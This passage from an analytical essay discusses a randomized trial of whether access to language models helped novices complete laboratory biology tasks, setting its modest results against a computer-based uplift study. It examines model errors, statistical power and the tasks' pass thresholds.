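There was good reason to expect a large effect. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) had found that the top models beat the reported expert scores on several tests, including one on planning DNA cloning. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the group without them.

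5.2% of the group with models completed them (4 of 77 people), compared with 6.6% of the group without (5 of 76). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of participants succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in that group succeeded. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6.

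Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the cloning task. Participants with access to models asked for their first materials sooner, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. The researchers suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. This fits the argument that errors limit how much models help novices, but the errors they describe concern which material to use rather than how much, and they did not count numerical errors.

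Some tasks did have numerical pass marks, and these varied widely in strictness. In the pipetting task, people had to make 15 dilutions of a dye, each within 5% of the right concentration. So few managed it at first that the researchers let people move on to other tasks with errors of up to 10%. In the RNA task, an answer within a factor of two was good enough. Someone whose arithmetic slip made a result 20% too high would fail the pipetting task but pass the RNA task, while someone who forgot a tenfold dilution would fail both. But a failed dilution could also be due to poor pipetting, so the pass rates can't show how often a model's number caused the failure.

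People could also repeat every task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, so they had a chance to recover from a wrong number. The trial may therefore understate how much such errors would matter if materials or time were short. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in seeing how to do things.

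Novices gained much more from models when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, it rose from 5% to 28%, above the 22% that specialists had averaged on the full test. The novices only had to give an answer or write code. In the laboratory, someone also has to carry out the advice, and a wrong volume or a contaminated dish can make an experiment fail even when the plan is good.

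The two studies used different tasks that required different kinds of skill, so numbers alone can't explain the difference between their results. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. They saved the participants' conversations with the models. Researchers could search those for wrong concentrations, volumes and times, check which ones participants followed, and compare the findings with the laboratory outcomes.
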